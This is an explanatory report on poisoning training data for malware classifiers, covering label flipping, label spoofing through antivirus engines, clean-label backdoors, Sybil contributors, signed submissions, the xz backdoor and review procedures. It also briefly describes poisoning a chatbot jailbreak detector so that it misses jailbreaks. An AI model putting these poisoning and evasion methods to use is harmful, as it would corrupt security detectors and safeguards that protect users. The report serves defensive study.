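A neural network that trains only on new data tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is a replay buffer, a store of old examples that the maintainers mix into every update. This saves them from retraining on the full dataset, but the network also trains again on any wrong labels in the buffer at every later update.

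In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) poisoned such a buffer in a system that sorts network traffic into harmless connections and seven kinds of attack. The system learned these eight classes in four rounds, two at a time. Its accuracy was 0.9995 with a clean buffer and 0.0053 with a poisoned one, at a reported poisoning rate of 1 per cent.

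That 1 per cent is the size of the buffer relative to the training data, and the attack flipped every label in the buffer. The same system trained with no buffer scored 0.0052, so the false labels did no more harm than deleting the buffer. The two kinds of attack introduced in the last round make up the same share of the test connections (1,181 of 227,723, or 0.52 per cent), and apparently the system got those right and nearly everything else wrong.

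The collapse also depends on an unusual training schedule in which harmless traffic, about 77 per cent of the data, appears only in the first round. Ariffin and colleagues consider this unrealistic. When they included harmless traffic in every round, the system without a buffer still ended at 0.77. They didn't test the flipped buffer under that schedule, but the damage would probably have been far smaller.

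Ariffin and colleagues also tried a backdoor, altering the timing data of some stored connections and labelling them harmless. Accuracy stayed above 0.97, and in six of nine measurements at least 95 per cent of the attack traffic with that timing passed as harmless. The other three measurements were above 100 per cent, which they attribute to how they estimated success. The backdoor is more worrying for a maintainer than an attack that cuts accuracy to half a per cent, because the maintainer would quickly take such an inaccurate detector out of service.

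### What carries over to security data

The limit on visible accuracy loss also applies to security classifiers, because it holds for any classifier and any data. Concentrating wrong labels works well here too, and may even work better on security data than on pictures, because malware comes in families of near-identical files and attackers can produce variants automatically.

Some types of classifier can learn a false verdict about one small region better than others. Decision trees can separate a small group of similar files and give it its own score, so the region formula describes these classifiers fairly well. A linear model uses the same feature weights for all files, so three hundred false labels either fail to outweigh the rest of the data or also shift verdicts on unrelated files, where somebody may notice. This could be why so few of the chosen digits in Gupta and colleagues' experiment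 changed class.

The studies of vehicle sounds, linear classifiers, FLIP and the replay buffer differ from Siftpack more in the attacker's position than in the data. In those studies, the attacker changes labels on samples that other people collected. A Siftpack contributor can only add her own packages, so she has to outnumber the honest samples instead of relabelling them. In the example, that took 201 additions instead of 101 flips. Siftpack would let attackers mislabel other people's samples if it allowed users to vote on existing packages or paid outsiders to label a backlog.

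FLIP faces further obstacles. It copies the step-by-step training of a neural network, but many malware detectors, including the ones Košťál and Jureček trained, consist of decision trees, which don't learn that way. The attacker also needs most of the training samples, must be free to choose the label of any of them, and must later add the trigger to malware without breaking it. Nobody in these studies tried FLIP on security data. Jha and colleagues showed that a variant works when one model learns from another's outputs, and security companies often take labels from each other's scanners. But the variant relies on finely graded probabilities, and a scanner's "malicious" or "safe" label carries much less information.

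These experiments all poison a fixed dataset, while Siftpack retrains every month on a growing one, so none of them measured how later correct labels can undo an attack. The family in the example has 300 false labels and 200 correct ones. At Siftpack's threshold of 0.6, it passes as safe until it has 450 correct labels. If the malware spreads widely, honest users may report another 250 copies within weeks, and the attacker has to keep adding false labels to prevent detection. Malware aimed at a handful of victims might never collect that many reports. A higher threshold delays detection, and at 0.871 the family would pass as safe until it had 2,026 correct labels.

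## Can a contributor poison the classifier without choosing the label?

Yes, a contributor can do this even though many projects ignore the submitter's label and use antivirus engines to label each sample. The contributor can alter a sample so that the engines mislabel it, or plant a backdoor using only correctly labeled samples. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on real malware data. In each experiment, however, they put the poisoned samples into the training set themselves, so the results don't show how often a real project would have collected them.

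### Turning many verdicts into one label

Suppose Siftpack stops trusting its contributors' labels and instead sends each package to VirusTotal, where about 70 engines scan it. Siftpack labels the package "malicious" if at least t engines flag it. This detection threshold, t, is separate from the threshold of 0.6 that Siftpack applies to its own classifier's scores.

Researchers often label a file as malicious when enough VirusTotal engines flag it. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, reviewed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their labelling, 82 used a detection threshold, and 50 papers counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it. Yang and colleagues describe about ten detections as a common requirement. The EMBER dataset required 40.

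Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files every day for a year. With a detection threshold of one, 41.6 per cent of the files changed label at least once. With a threshold of two, only 3.1 per cent did, and the figure stayed below 10 per cent for all thresholds from two to 31. At 40, it rose to 30.2 per cent. Most of the papers in the review relied on a single scan, so they kept the label the engines gave that day.

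Stable labels can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues also scrambled the code of harmless programs, as some developers do to prevent copying. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one of these files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70 per cent of them. To make 95 per cent of the "malicious" labels correct, the team had to set the detection threshold between 45 and 55, and at that level it caught only about half the malware. For harmless programs with ordinary code, any threshold from 2 to 15 worked well. The scrambled files came from two programs, so the exact figures mean little, but the results show that many engines treat scrambled code as a sign of malware.

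Ten detections are also weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. In the same study, one group of six engines gave nearly identical verdicts on 98 per cent of the files, and another group of four did so on 97 per cent. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because about half of the files had no detections on the first day. But some vendors use another company's engine, and others change their verdicts soon after a competitor does. If the two groups still behave this way, one mistake in each could produce ten detections.

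### Why a small change can fool the engines and not the classifier

Antivirus engines rely heavily on signatures, so one short fragment can determine whether they flag a file. A trained classifier usually combines features from the whole file. If Siftpack's features record whether the code opens files or contacts the network, an inactive fragment of old malware in a data file changes none of them.

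Write φ(x) for the features of a package x and L(x) for the label it gets from the engines. The attacker needs an altered package x′ for which

φ(x′) ≈ φ(x) but L(x′) ≠ L(x)

The training set then contains the features of x with the wrong label, much as if the attacker had flipped the label by hand. With enough altered copies, the classifier mislabels the original x. This is label spoofing, the technique that fooled Microsoft's automated system in 2013.

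### Android apps that looked infected

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) measured how label spoofing affects a trained classifier. Their attack, AndroVenom, adds something the engines recognise as malicious to a legitimate Android app, in a place that common Android classifiers ignore. The app remains harmless. In the version a journal accepted in 2026, they say they are, to their knowledge, the first to identify this kind of attack, but the doctored files of 2013 came earlier.

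The team first uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. All of them were flagged, by an average of 13 of 62 engines. As a control, the team unpacked and repacked 20,284 apps without adding anything malicious, and no engine flagged any of them, so the added material caused the detections. A threshold of ten detections would have labelled most of the altered apps "malicious", while a threshold of 20 would probably have rejected most of them. However, two apps that the paper describes separately reached 22 detections.

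A second test used nine Android antivirus products without internet access. Each of the 19,067 altered apps that the team managed to install was flagged by at least one product. The paper gives the average detection rate as 2 per cent, which can't be right, because one detection from nine products is a rate of 11 per cent, and every app had at least one.

Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning to avoid polluting VirusTotal further. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained the classifiers on 80 per cent of them. At a total poisoning rate of 1 per cent, 328 safe apps in the training set were labelled "malicious". The table below shows each classifier's recall, in per cent, with the threshold set so that either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of safe apps cause a false alarm. The first three models use an app's permissions, system calls and network addresses as features.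 The two random forests use the order of system calls and the links between functions. Boosted trees are a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Model | 1% false alarms: no poison | 1% poison | 10% poison | 0.1% false alarms: no poison | 1% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 92.4 | 91.4 | 74.6 | 60.1 | 56.9 | 39.7 |
| Boosted trees | 96.5 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 76.8 |
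| Neural network | 90.3 | 88.3 | 56.6 | 54.9 | 43.3 | 6.2 |
| Random forest, call order | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 56.4 | 50.1 |
| Random forest, function links | 88.4 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 67.8 | 66.0 | 62.8 |

Recall falls because the false labels raise the scores of safe apps, which raises the classifier's threshold, much as in Dolejš and colleagues' experiment.

The table doesn't support the claim by Lan and colleagues that 1 per cent of poison is enough for a denial of service, their term for an availability attack. At that level of poison, no model lost more than two points of recall when a 1 per cent false-alarm rate was allowed. The neural network lost 11.6 points under the stricter limit, but its recall already had a standard deviation of about 13.5 points between runs. Results at the stricter limit are noisy because each test set had about 4,000 safe apps, so four false alarms were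 enough to fix the threshold. At 10 per cent poison, the linear SVM and the neural network became much worse, while the boosted trees still caught 94.1 per cent of malware at the looser limit.

The attack on a single app, TikTok, needed far less poison. The team added slightly different versions of the app labelled "malicious". With five of these in the training set (0.015 per cent of it), four of the five models flagged the genuine app in all ten runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate allowed. The fifth model, the neural network, flagged it in eight runs. Recall on other apps hardly changed.

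Under the stricter limit, the result depended on the model. With five false samples, the random forests flagged TikTok in eight or nine of the ten runs. The boosted trees needed 500 to flag it in every run, and the linear SVM never did, even with 1,000. Since TikTok was the only target, it is unclear whether five samples would be enough for other apps.

The false versions of TikTok existed only as rows of features. A real attacker would have to build working copies, get enough antivirus engines to flag them and wait for someone to collect them. Lan and colleagues add that antivirus companies could recognise some genuine apps by the developer's digital signature, which repacking destroys. A list of such signatures would protect TikTok whatever score the classifier gave it.

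The team also tested a filter that discards training samples whose labels differ from those of the most similar samples. Against 100 false versions of TikTok, with 1 per cent of false alarms allowed, the attack still succeeded in at least nine of ten runs on every model. The false versions resembled each other most and all had the same label, so the filter found no disagreement. Under the stricter limit on false alarms, the filter's stronger setting stopped the attack on the boosted trees and both random forests. On unpoisoned data, however, that setting lowered the recall of the boosted trees from 88.2 to 72.6 per cent and that of the call-order random forest from 58.9 to 12.1 per cent.

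### Windows files in both directions

An attacker who uses AndroVenom has to know which parts of an app the classifier ignores, and can only make safe apps look malicious. Yang and colleagues designed an attack, Bi-Iocane, that has neither restriction. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier and only observes how antivirus engines label files.

The team installed 13 engines on its own computers and collected 241,070 Windows files. Against single engines, small alterations changed a "malicious" label to "safe" in 91 per cent of attempts. Changing "safe" to "malicious" worked in 86 per cent of attempts on ten engines and never on the other three. On average, the alterations affected less than 0.01 per cent of each malicious file and 0.13 per cent of each safe one.

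The researchers then chose 60 targets, 30 malicious and 30 safe, and added altered near-copies of each to the training data. They trained eight very different detectors, including some that read a file's raw bytes and others that turn the file into a picture. Before the poisoning, all eight classified every target correctly. The table shows the average attack success rate when the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone and when they came from all 13 engines, with a detection threshold of one.

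| Poisoned files per target | Poisoning rate per target (%) | Poisoning rate in total (%) | Success, Defender labels (%) | Success, 13-engine labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.220 | 64.58 | 56.25 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.404 | 79.79 | 70.42 |
| 25 | 0.015 | 0.955 | 90.63 | 82.08 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 1.874 | 94.79 | 83.33 |
| 100 | 0.060 | 3.711 | 97.92 | 92.08 |

The paper's abstract gives the success rate of 92.08 per cent alongside a poisoning rate of 0.06 per cent, but that poisoning rate is per target. In total, poison made up 3.7 per cent of the training set. In a separate test with one target at a time, 100 files were enough to make all eight detectors classify the WannaCry ransomware as safe, and another 100 made them flag the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software.

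With labels from all 13 engines, hiding malware succeeded more often (96.66 per cent) than defaming safe software (87.50 per cent). Yang and colleagues suspect that the changes needed to fool many engines made the safe files less similar to their originals, so the false labels had less effect on the originals.

As with other targeted attacks, the poisoning was very hard to detect from ordinary accuracy figures. The average F1 score on clean files was 97.43 per cent without poison and fell by at most 0.15 points with it.

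Six existing defences did little better. With the 13-engine labels, the attack still succeeded against 82 to 87 per cent of the targets on average, and with Defender's labels against 89 to 93 per cent. Five of the defences removed the most suspicious 5 per cent of the files in each class, and the sixth trained separate models on five parts of the data and combined their predictions by vote. The poison made up less than 5 per cent of each class, so the five filters could have removed all of it, but they mostly removed unpoisoned files. Among the exceptions, one filter cut the success rate from 100 to 55 per cent on a detector that turns files into pictures.

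The team also uploaded altered versions of the 60 targets to VirusTotal. The average number of detections for the safe files rose from 0 to 25.90, well above the common threshold of ten. For the malware, it fell from 52.40 to 29.43, still far too many for a "safe" label. Yang and colleagues estimate that they could fool more engines without changing the files much, but they haven't shown this. They therefore demonstrated defamation on VirusTotal itself, but fully hid malware only from the 13 engines in the laboratory.

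All the success rates apply only if the victim collects the poisoned files. Yang and colleagues did not test the attack against checks on where a file came from, duplicate filters, later rescans or manual review, which they list as a limitation. A duplicate filter looks promising because the attack relies on many copies that differ only slightly. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of very similar files or giving them less weight in training.

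### Which detection threshold is safest?

A project that uses a single detection threshold has to choose whether to protect the labels of malware or those of safe files. At a threshold of ten, altered malware with about 29 detections keeps its correct label, but altered safe Android apps, with 13, and altered safe Windows files, with 26, are also labelled "malicious". At 40, the safe items keep their correct label, but the malware does not. A project that labelled everything below 40 "safe" would add the attacker's malware to its training set with the label the attacker wanted.

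Siftpack would do better with two thresholds, labelling a package "safe" if at most one engine flags it and "malicious" if at least 40 do. It could leave everything in between out of the training set until somebody has examined it. Judging by the average counts, this would have kept out all three kinds of altered file, though some files may have counts far from the average.

The disadvantage is that much real malware would also end up in the middle group. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 48.6 per cent of the files had at least two detections on every day of the study, but only 16.4 per cent always had at least 40. The middle group would probably include many new kinds of malware, which few engines recognise at first and which are the most important for Siftpack to learn.

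### Backdoors with correct labels

Perfect labels would stop label spoofing but not clean-label backdoors. Severi and colleagues studied these backdoors because companies usually take labels from groups of antivirus engines, which the researchers assumed an attacker couldn't control.

A trigger in correctly labelled safe files can later help malware pass as safe. Suppose the classifier adds up evidence on the log-odds scale, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score. During training, each safe package with the trigger slightly lowers the trigger's contribution, and nothing raises it again because no malicious training package contains the trigger. A malicious package with a score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, and Siftpack's threshold of 0.6 corresponds to 0.41. If the trigger contributes −2.54, adding it lowers the package's log-odds to 0.40, just below the threshold, and the package passes as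 safe.

Severi and colleagues tested this on 600,000 Windows files from EMBER. They put a trigger made of 8 of the 2,351 features into 6,000 safe files, or 1 per cent of the training set. A clean classifier had caught all the malware later used to test the trigger, but the poisoned classifier caught less than 3 per cent of it once it carried the trigger. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points on average.

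That attacker could change features freely. When the team limited the trigger to the 17 features its tool could change in real files, the same type of classifier missed 17 to 44 per cent of the malware carrying it, depending on how the team chose the trigger. Adding the trigger also stopped more than a third of the malware from working in tests. The safe files kept their correct labels, and neither of the two antivirus products the team tried changed its verdict on them.

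The most effective triggers were also the easiest to detect. When the trigger used unusual combinations of features, one anomaly filter removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with more than 11,000 legitimate ones. When the trigger used a combination that already occurred in ordinary safe software, the same filter found only 204 of the 6,000. However, the classifier missed only 17 per cent of the malware with that trigger, so this attacker had to give up much of the effect to stay hidden.

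Classifiers that examine prompts are vulnerable too. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules. They poisoned 1 per cent of the data used to retrain the detector, without choosing any labels, and made it flag up to 100 per cent of certain harmless prompts or miss up to 96 per cent of jailbreaks.

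## What does a signed submission prove?

A valid signature proves that somebody who controlled a particular key approved a particular record, and that nobody has changed the record since. It doesn't prove that the label is true, that the key's rightful owner was using it, or that two keys belong to two people. Signatures therefore do little to keep a contributor's false labels out of a training set. They are more useful after a false label is found, when maintainers want to find everything else signed with the same key.

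### Signing one label

Suppose the contributor from the first section sends Siftpack her password stealer again, this time signed. She has a private key, which she keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see.

1. Her software runs the package through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, h. Changing a single byte of the package gives a completely different h.
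2. The software writes a record, m = (h, "malicious", time, public key).
3. It computes a signature, σ = Sign(private key, m).
4. Siftpack hashes the package it received and compares the result with h. It then runs Verify(public key, m, σ), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced σ for exactly this record. If someone has changed the label to "safe" on the way, the check fails.
5. Siftpack enters m and σ in a public append-only log, to which anyone can add but from which nobody can delete unnoticed.

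Such a log usually uses a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which the operator signs and publishes. Any change to an old entry changes that final hash, so people who kept an earlier copy can detect the tampering. The log is also better evidence of a submission's date than the record is, because the contributor could write any date into m.

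Signed submissions protect Siftpack against one of the stronger attackers in the earlier examples, who could relabel other people's samples. Siftpack can detect those changes if it verifies every signature before training. Signatures don't prevent label spoofing, because the attacker can truthfully sign for the altered file and let the antivirus engines assign the false label.

Raucle's *Sigstore for AI Threats* (2026) describes a similar design for sharing patterns that detect prompt injection, which is text written to make a chatbot follow an outsider's instructions. Each pattern has a hash and a signature, and users choose which publishers' keys to accept. The release it describes has no transparency log yet, so a publisher could quietly withdraw a pattern. Choosing keys in advance works for a few known publishers, but Siftpack is meant to accept labels from strangers.

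### Signing with an account

Many volunteers have no signing key and would struggle to keep one safe. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, lets them use a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account instead. The contributor's program creates a temporary key pair in memory and gets an identity token in which the account provider, such as GitHub, confirms that she has logged in. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to her account. The program signs the record, destroys the private key, and uploads the record's hash, the public key and the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

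To verify the record later, Siftpack checks the signature and certificate and confirms that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* introduces the log's second version, in which a separate timestamp service provides the signing time and the log returns a proof that it contains the entry.

According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, such a signature guarantees that the signer logged in to the named account at the stated time. The account may still have been compromised, and the signed file may be harmful, so a project needs its own policy on which accounts it trusts, and for what.

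### Stolen accounts

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious npm package files under the name of TanStack, a JavaScript project. All carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and from what source a package was built. The attackers had run their own code inside TanStack's automated release process, where it copied the identity token from memory. According to SLSA (2026), a security framework for software builds, the provenance correctly named the project's repository and release process. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reports that on 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 more malicious packages, again with valid provenance.

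A thief who takes over a Siftpack contributor's account can also sign false labels, and inherits her good record. Two-factor authentication makes the theft harder. Sigstore recommends it but can't check through the login protocol whether an account uses it.

The log can reveal a theft if somebody reads it. Sigstore's *Security model* relies on users to look for certificates that they didn't request, and a volunteer who reports a few packages a year probably won't. Siftpack could instead email each contributor a list of the labels signed in her name. In the TanStack case, the release runs that published the malicious packages had failed, which the signatures didn't show. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

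### A trusted contributor who turned

The xz backdoor of 2024 shows what a patient contributor can do with earned trust, although it was an attack on code rather than labels. (A backdoor here is hidden access to a computer, not a rule that a classifier has learned.) xz is a compression tool used across Linux systems. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless patch. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how, in spring 2022, two other correspondents, both probably invented, began complaining about the maintainer Lasse Collin's slow progress and urging him to hand over control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code directly.

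In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in some test files and released a version of xz that activated it. The code would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux systems without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it in late March because logins on his test systems were using too much processor time.

The signatures on the two backdoored releases were genuine. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both. Björn Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that the same key had apparently signed older releases. He wrote that either the attacker had been preparing for a long time or somebody had stolen an honest developer's key. The signatures were consistent with both explanations. Freund wrote on the oss-sec security mailing list that a compromised system was the less likely explanation, because Jia Tan had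 written to several lists about supposed fixes.

A record of past errors would not have helped either, because Jia Tan made no malicious commits (sets of changes) until the attack began. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) counts only eight, all from 2024. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) puts Jia Tan's output at more than 500 patches across several projects, so the malicious share was below about 1.6 per cent even at the end. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that most of the legitimate-looking work is still in xz.

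Knowing who made each change did help with the cleanup. Collin went through almost three years of Jia Tan's changes to find the malicious ones. Signed labels would similarly let Siftpack list everything submitted under a suspect key, but that wouldn't remove those labels' effect from a trained model.

An attacker who targets labels may need much less time than Jia Tan, who spent more than a year getting into a position to publish releases. An ordinary Siftpack contributor can already influence the training set. Correct labels are also easy to produce, because an attacker can copy them from public lists or report their own malware.

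Practitioners disagree about how much the contributor's identity should matter. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) describes an industry meeting where several participants said they assume that any commit could be malicious. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a government meeting where participants stressed the importance of knowing who had developed the software and how far to trust them. Treating every submission as suspect is the safer policy against another Jia Tan, but three volunteers can't review every package by hand each month, so they need some way to decide where to look first.

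### One person with many keys

Sybil identities are multiple accounts or keys controlled by one person. A new key pair is free and takes less than a second to create, and accounts are not much harder to get. Krohlas (2026), in *How to report suspicious activity to Spamhaus (with all the right info!)*, writes that anyone with a GitHub, LinkedIn or Google account can send reports to Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blocklists. Spamhaus limits how fast users can submit, but a limit on each account can't stop someone who keeps opening new ones.

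Suppose Siftpack accepts at most ten labels per account about any one malware family. In the first section's example, an attacker would then need 21 accounts to submit the 201 false labels required against 300 honest reports, but only one account against three honest reports. The limit therefore helps least when a campaign is new and few honest reports exist.

Linking accounts to one person is difficult even in hindsight. Many of the accounts that supported Jia Tan used email addresses that had never appeared elsewhere, not even in leaked data. That is suspicious, but a careful researcher might also keep a separate address for malware reports. Przymus and Durieux analysed 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages and found other accounts with similar patterns of activity, but no direct links. They couldn't tell whether the developer who contributed a function that the backdoor later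 used was an accomplice.

### How projects score their contributors

A signature makes it possible to record each key's past labels. Several projects use such records to decide whose reports to trust. The projects' descriptions of these schemes are evidence of how they are designed, but not of how many false reports they stop.

*The beta nature of the Threat Intel Community Portal* (Spamhaus, 2023) describes a plan to score contributors by the accuracy of their reports and by how well the reports fit Spamhaus's listing rules. Reports from "trusted" contributors would then reach some of its data sets sooner. At the time, Spamhaus counted how many of a contributor's reports matched its own detections. That measure favours people who report known threats over those who find new ones, and an attacker could raise their count without contributing anything useful. The portal's leaderboards for April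 2026 rank contributors by number of reports and by monthly growth, neither of which measures accuracy. However, a high rank doesn't put a contributor's reports straight onto a blocklist, because Spamhaus runs its own checks on each one.

ThreatFox is a platform for sharing indicators of infection, such as malicious domains. abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that a person reviews submissions by default, but those from a "Trusted Reporter" go live without further review. This saves work, but it also lets an attacker skip review by stealing a trusted account or spending months earning the status. Honest reporters can also be fooled. The FAQ warns of malware samples containing fake indicators, made to poison such platforms or damage the reputation of legitimate sites.

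ThreatFox contributors also rate their own confidence in each report, according to PortSwigger's *OSINT resource used to share C2 servers, payloads, and other IoCs*. These self-ratings offer no protection against someone who lies. At Chainabuse, a site for reporting cryptocurrency scams, staff assign the rating instead. The site reserves its "Trusted Contributor" badge for partners it has already vetted, according to TRM Labs' *Verifying the accuracy of reported information*.

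Superagent's *Contributor Trust*, a commercial product for code contributions, bases 25 per cent of its score on identity, 45 per cent on behaviour and 30 per cent on the content of past work. Missing information doesn't lower the score, and a single finding of malicious intent stops affecting it after two years. This limit helps people who have reformed, but the xz attacker was willing to wait more than two years. The current version doesn't link accounts that belong to the same person.

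### What ARMS would add

Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025), in *ARMS*, propose a reputation system that would follow contributors from one open-source project to another. It would score them from 0 to 1 on each of seven signals, including the security flaws in their code, how quickly they fix them, and whether their projects use code signing. The basic reputation of a contributor a is a weighted sum:

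R₀(a) = α₁ · Score₁(a) + α₂ · Score₂(a) + … + α₇ · Score₇(a)

The weights α would reflect how useful each signal turns out to be, and work on widely used packages would count for more. The system would then adjust the total for the contributor's time in the community and connections to other developers, and compare it with other contributors' totals. Contributors with low scores would face stricter review, such as a second reviewer, and those with short histories would face extra checks instead of rejection.

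Kalu and colleagues argue that Jia Tan would have scored low because the account was less than a year old and had few public contributions. That was true in October 2021, when the patches were harmless. By February 2024 the account was three years old and belonged to a co-maintainer with hundreds of contributions, so its score would presumably have been much higher. Kalu and colleagues concede that no reputation system works against insiders who build trust deliberately, but note that such attacks require substantial resources. They also leave stolen accounts out of scope. ARMS is still a proposal, with experiments planned but no results yet.

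Siftpack couldn't adopt the seven signals as they stand, because someone can be excellent at recognising malware without ever having published code. It could borrow the idea of weighting evidence by the number of people affected. A false label on a widespread password stealer would then count against a contributor more than one on an obscure test package.

### A hundred correct labels and five wrong ones

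Suppose a contributor has sent Siftpack 100 correct labels and five wrong ones. Her error rate is 5/105, or 4.8 per cent, so a rule that suspends anyone above 5 per cent would not suspend her. If all five wrong labels call the same malware family "safe", a classifier with a threshold of 0.6 will miss the family if it has no more than seven honest reports. With seven, the family's score is 7/12, or 0.58.

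An attacker who submits more correct labels can also submit more false ones and stay below the 5 per cent cut-off. With 1,000 correct labels, she could send 52 false ones. Honest contributors can also exceed the cut-off. Someone whose true error rate is 4 per cent has about a one in four chance of making six or more mistakes in 105 labels, which is enough to fail. The public npm lists that Guo and colleagues checked would fail too, because 18 per cent of their labels were wrong.

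Calculating the error rate for each family works better. Suppose the 105 labels cover 21 families, with five labels each. The contributor's error rate is 100 per cent for one family and zero for the other 20. If honest mistakes fell on labels at random, all five would land in one family about once in 4.6 million cases. But honest mistakes cluster, because a person who misunderstands one sample will probably misjudge its near-copies too. The pattern is therefore a good reason to examine that family, but weak evidence of malice.

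All these calculations assume that somebody knows which labels are wrong. If the maintainers check 20 of the 105 labels at random, there is a 34 per cent chance that they find none of the five wrong ones and record an error rate of zero.

Combining a cut-off with a limit on each account means large attacks take more work. To send ten false labels and stay below 5 per cent, an account needs 191 correct ones. The 21 accounts in the earlier example would need about 4,000 in total, a fifth of the size of Siftpack's training set, and the maintainers would probably notice so many new reports. To attack a family with three honest reports, however, an attacker still needs only one account and about 60 correct labels.

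### The cost of stricter identity checks

Siftpack could ask contributors for a passport or a reference from somebody it knows. This would make Sybil identities much harder to create, but it wouldn't protect a verified contributor's account from theft or stop her from turning hostile.

Przymus and Durieux also warn that too much scrutiny can alienate valuable contributors. Kalu and colleagues expect some people to contribute less if a system tracks and scores them. They would limit ARMS to important, security-sensitive projects, ask contributors for consent and show them what information it shares about them. Superagent shows its scores to maintainers but never to contributors.

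A malware classifier loses data when it loses reporters. Most of the malicious packages in Zhou and colleagues' collection had only one source each, so a reporter Siftpack turns away may be the only person with a copy of a package.

Researchers who investigate criminal groups have particular reason to stay anonymous. Sigstore puts the signer's account identity in a certificate and publishes the certificate in a permanent log, so a researcher who signs with her personal email address can't remove it later. Spamhaus never names its sources in its data sets, which protects them but prevents outsiders from checking who reported what. Siftpack could let researchers sign with a pseudonymous key. The public could then see which labels came from the same key, but not whether one person held several keys.

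A project of Siftpack's size would probably do best to let newcomers stay pseudonymous and ask them for more evidence about the package. Spamhaus already asks for a short reason and links to screenshots with the reports it receives. Siftpack could require strict identity checks only for contributors who want their labels to skip review, since stolen accounts and dishonest contributors do the most damage when nobody reviews their labels.

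## What can maintainers catch in a staging area?

Maintainers catch a poisoned submission when they open it and can tell from the item itself that the label is wrong. But a small team can open only a fraction of submissions, and many false labels look like ordinary differences of opinion. The most useful data come from a study of votes on phishing links and two studies of scanners for AI add-ons. None of these studies planted false labels and measured how many of them reviewers caught, so the catch rates in the examples below are assumptions.

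### From arrival to merge

If a contributor sends Siftpack a password stealer labelled "malicious", its review in the staging area could go like this:

1. Siftpack puts the package and its label in quarantine, where the training script can't read them. It keeps its own copy, because PyPI may delete the original within hours.
2. The contributor supplies evidence, such as the name of the file that copies the passwords and the address it sends them to.
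3. A script searches for duplicates and near-copies, and shows the reviewer how earlier contributors labelled them.
4. The reviewer reproduces the behaviour by installing the package on an isolated machine with fake passwords and watching what it sends.
5. If a mistake would be costly, for example because many people use the package, a second reviewer repeats the check without seeing the first result.
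6. A maintainer merges the submission into the training set and records who approved it.
7. If the package's developer appeals, or somebody finds an error, Siftpack corrects the label, keeps the old one on file and retrains without it.

Reproduction is a much better test of "malicious" labels than of "safe" ones. If the package sends the fake passwords to a stranger's server, the "malicious" label is right. If nothing happens, the package may be safe, or its malicious code may run only on a certain date or on a certain victim's machine. Siftpack could ask for more evidence with "safe" labels, such as a long public history, and leave unresolved packages out of the training set.

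### Three sets of rules

OpenSourceMalware publishes a four-stage review procedure. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, keeps a public repository of reports on malicious packages, with rules in its *How to contribute*. An undated forum thread, *Malware Triage Volunteer Opportunities?*, gives an older, informal account for PyPI. In it, Chris offered to help with malware reports, and an administrator explained how the team handled them.

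| | OpenSourceMalware | OpenSSF | PyPI, at the time of the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Trusted community members, moderators and specialists | Whoever reviews the proposed change on GitHub | PyPI's administrators |
| What a report needs | Evidence that clearly shows malicious intent | A structured file that passes automatic checks | An email to the administrators |
| Duplicates | A reviewer merges or marks them | The repository merges reports on the same package | Reports often overlap |
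| Corrections | Anyone may propose one, and the old version stays available | Anyone may propose an update | Not described |

All three collect only reports of malicious items, so their rules guard against defamation but not against a contributor who submits malware labelled "safe". At OpenSourceMalware, that contributor would have to get an existing record changed, which requires the same approval as a new report. Siftpack accepts both "malicious" and "safe" labels, so it needs rules for both.

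OpenSourceMalware says that a second reviewer "may" check severe or complex cases, and that false positives remain possible. It also invites contributors with strong records to become reviewers, so an attacker as patient as Jia Tan could build up a good record and become one.

OpenSSF requires review of every submission, even those from the project's own members. But one proposed change can contain a whole folder of reports, and a source that reports often and has few false positives can have its reports imported automatically. In its rules, OpenSSF calls the process new and untested but doesn't say whether anybody reads the individual reports from such a source. If nobody does, an attacker only has to fool the source, as somebody did with antivirus vendors in 2013.

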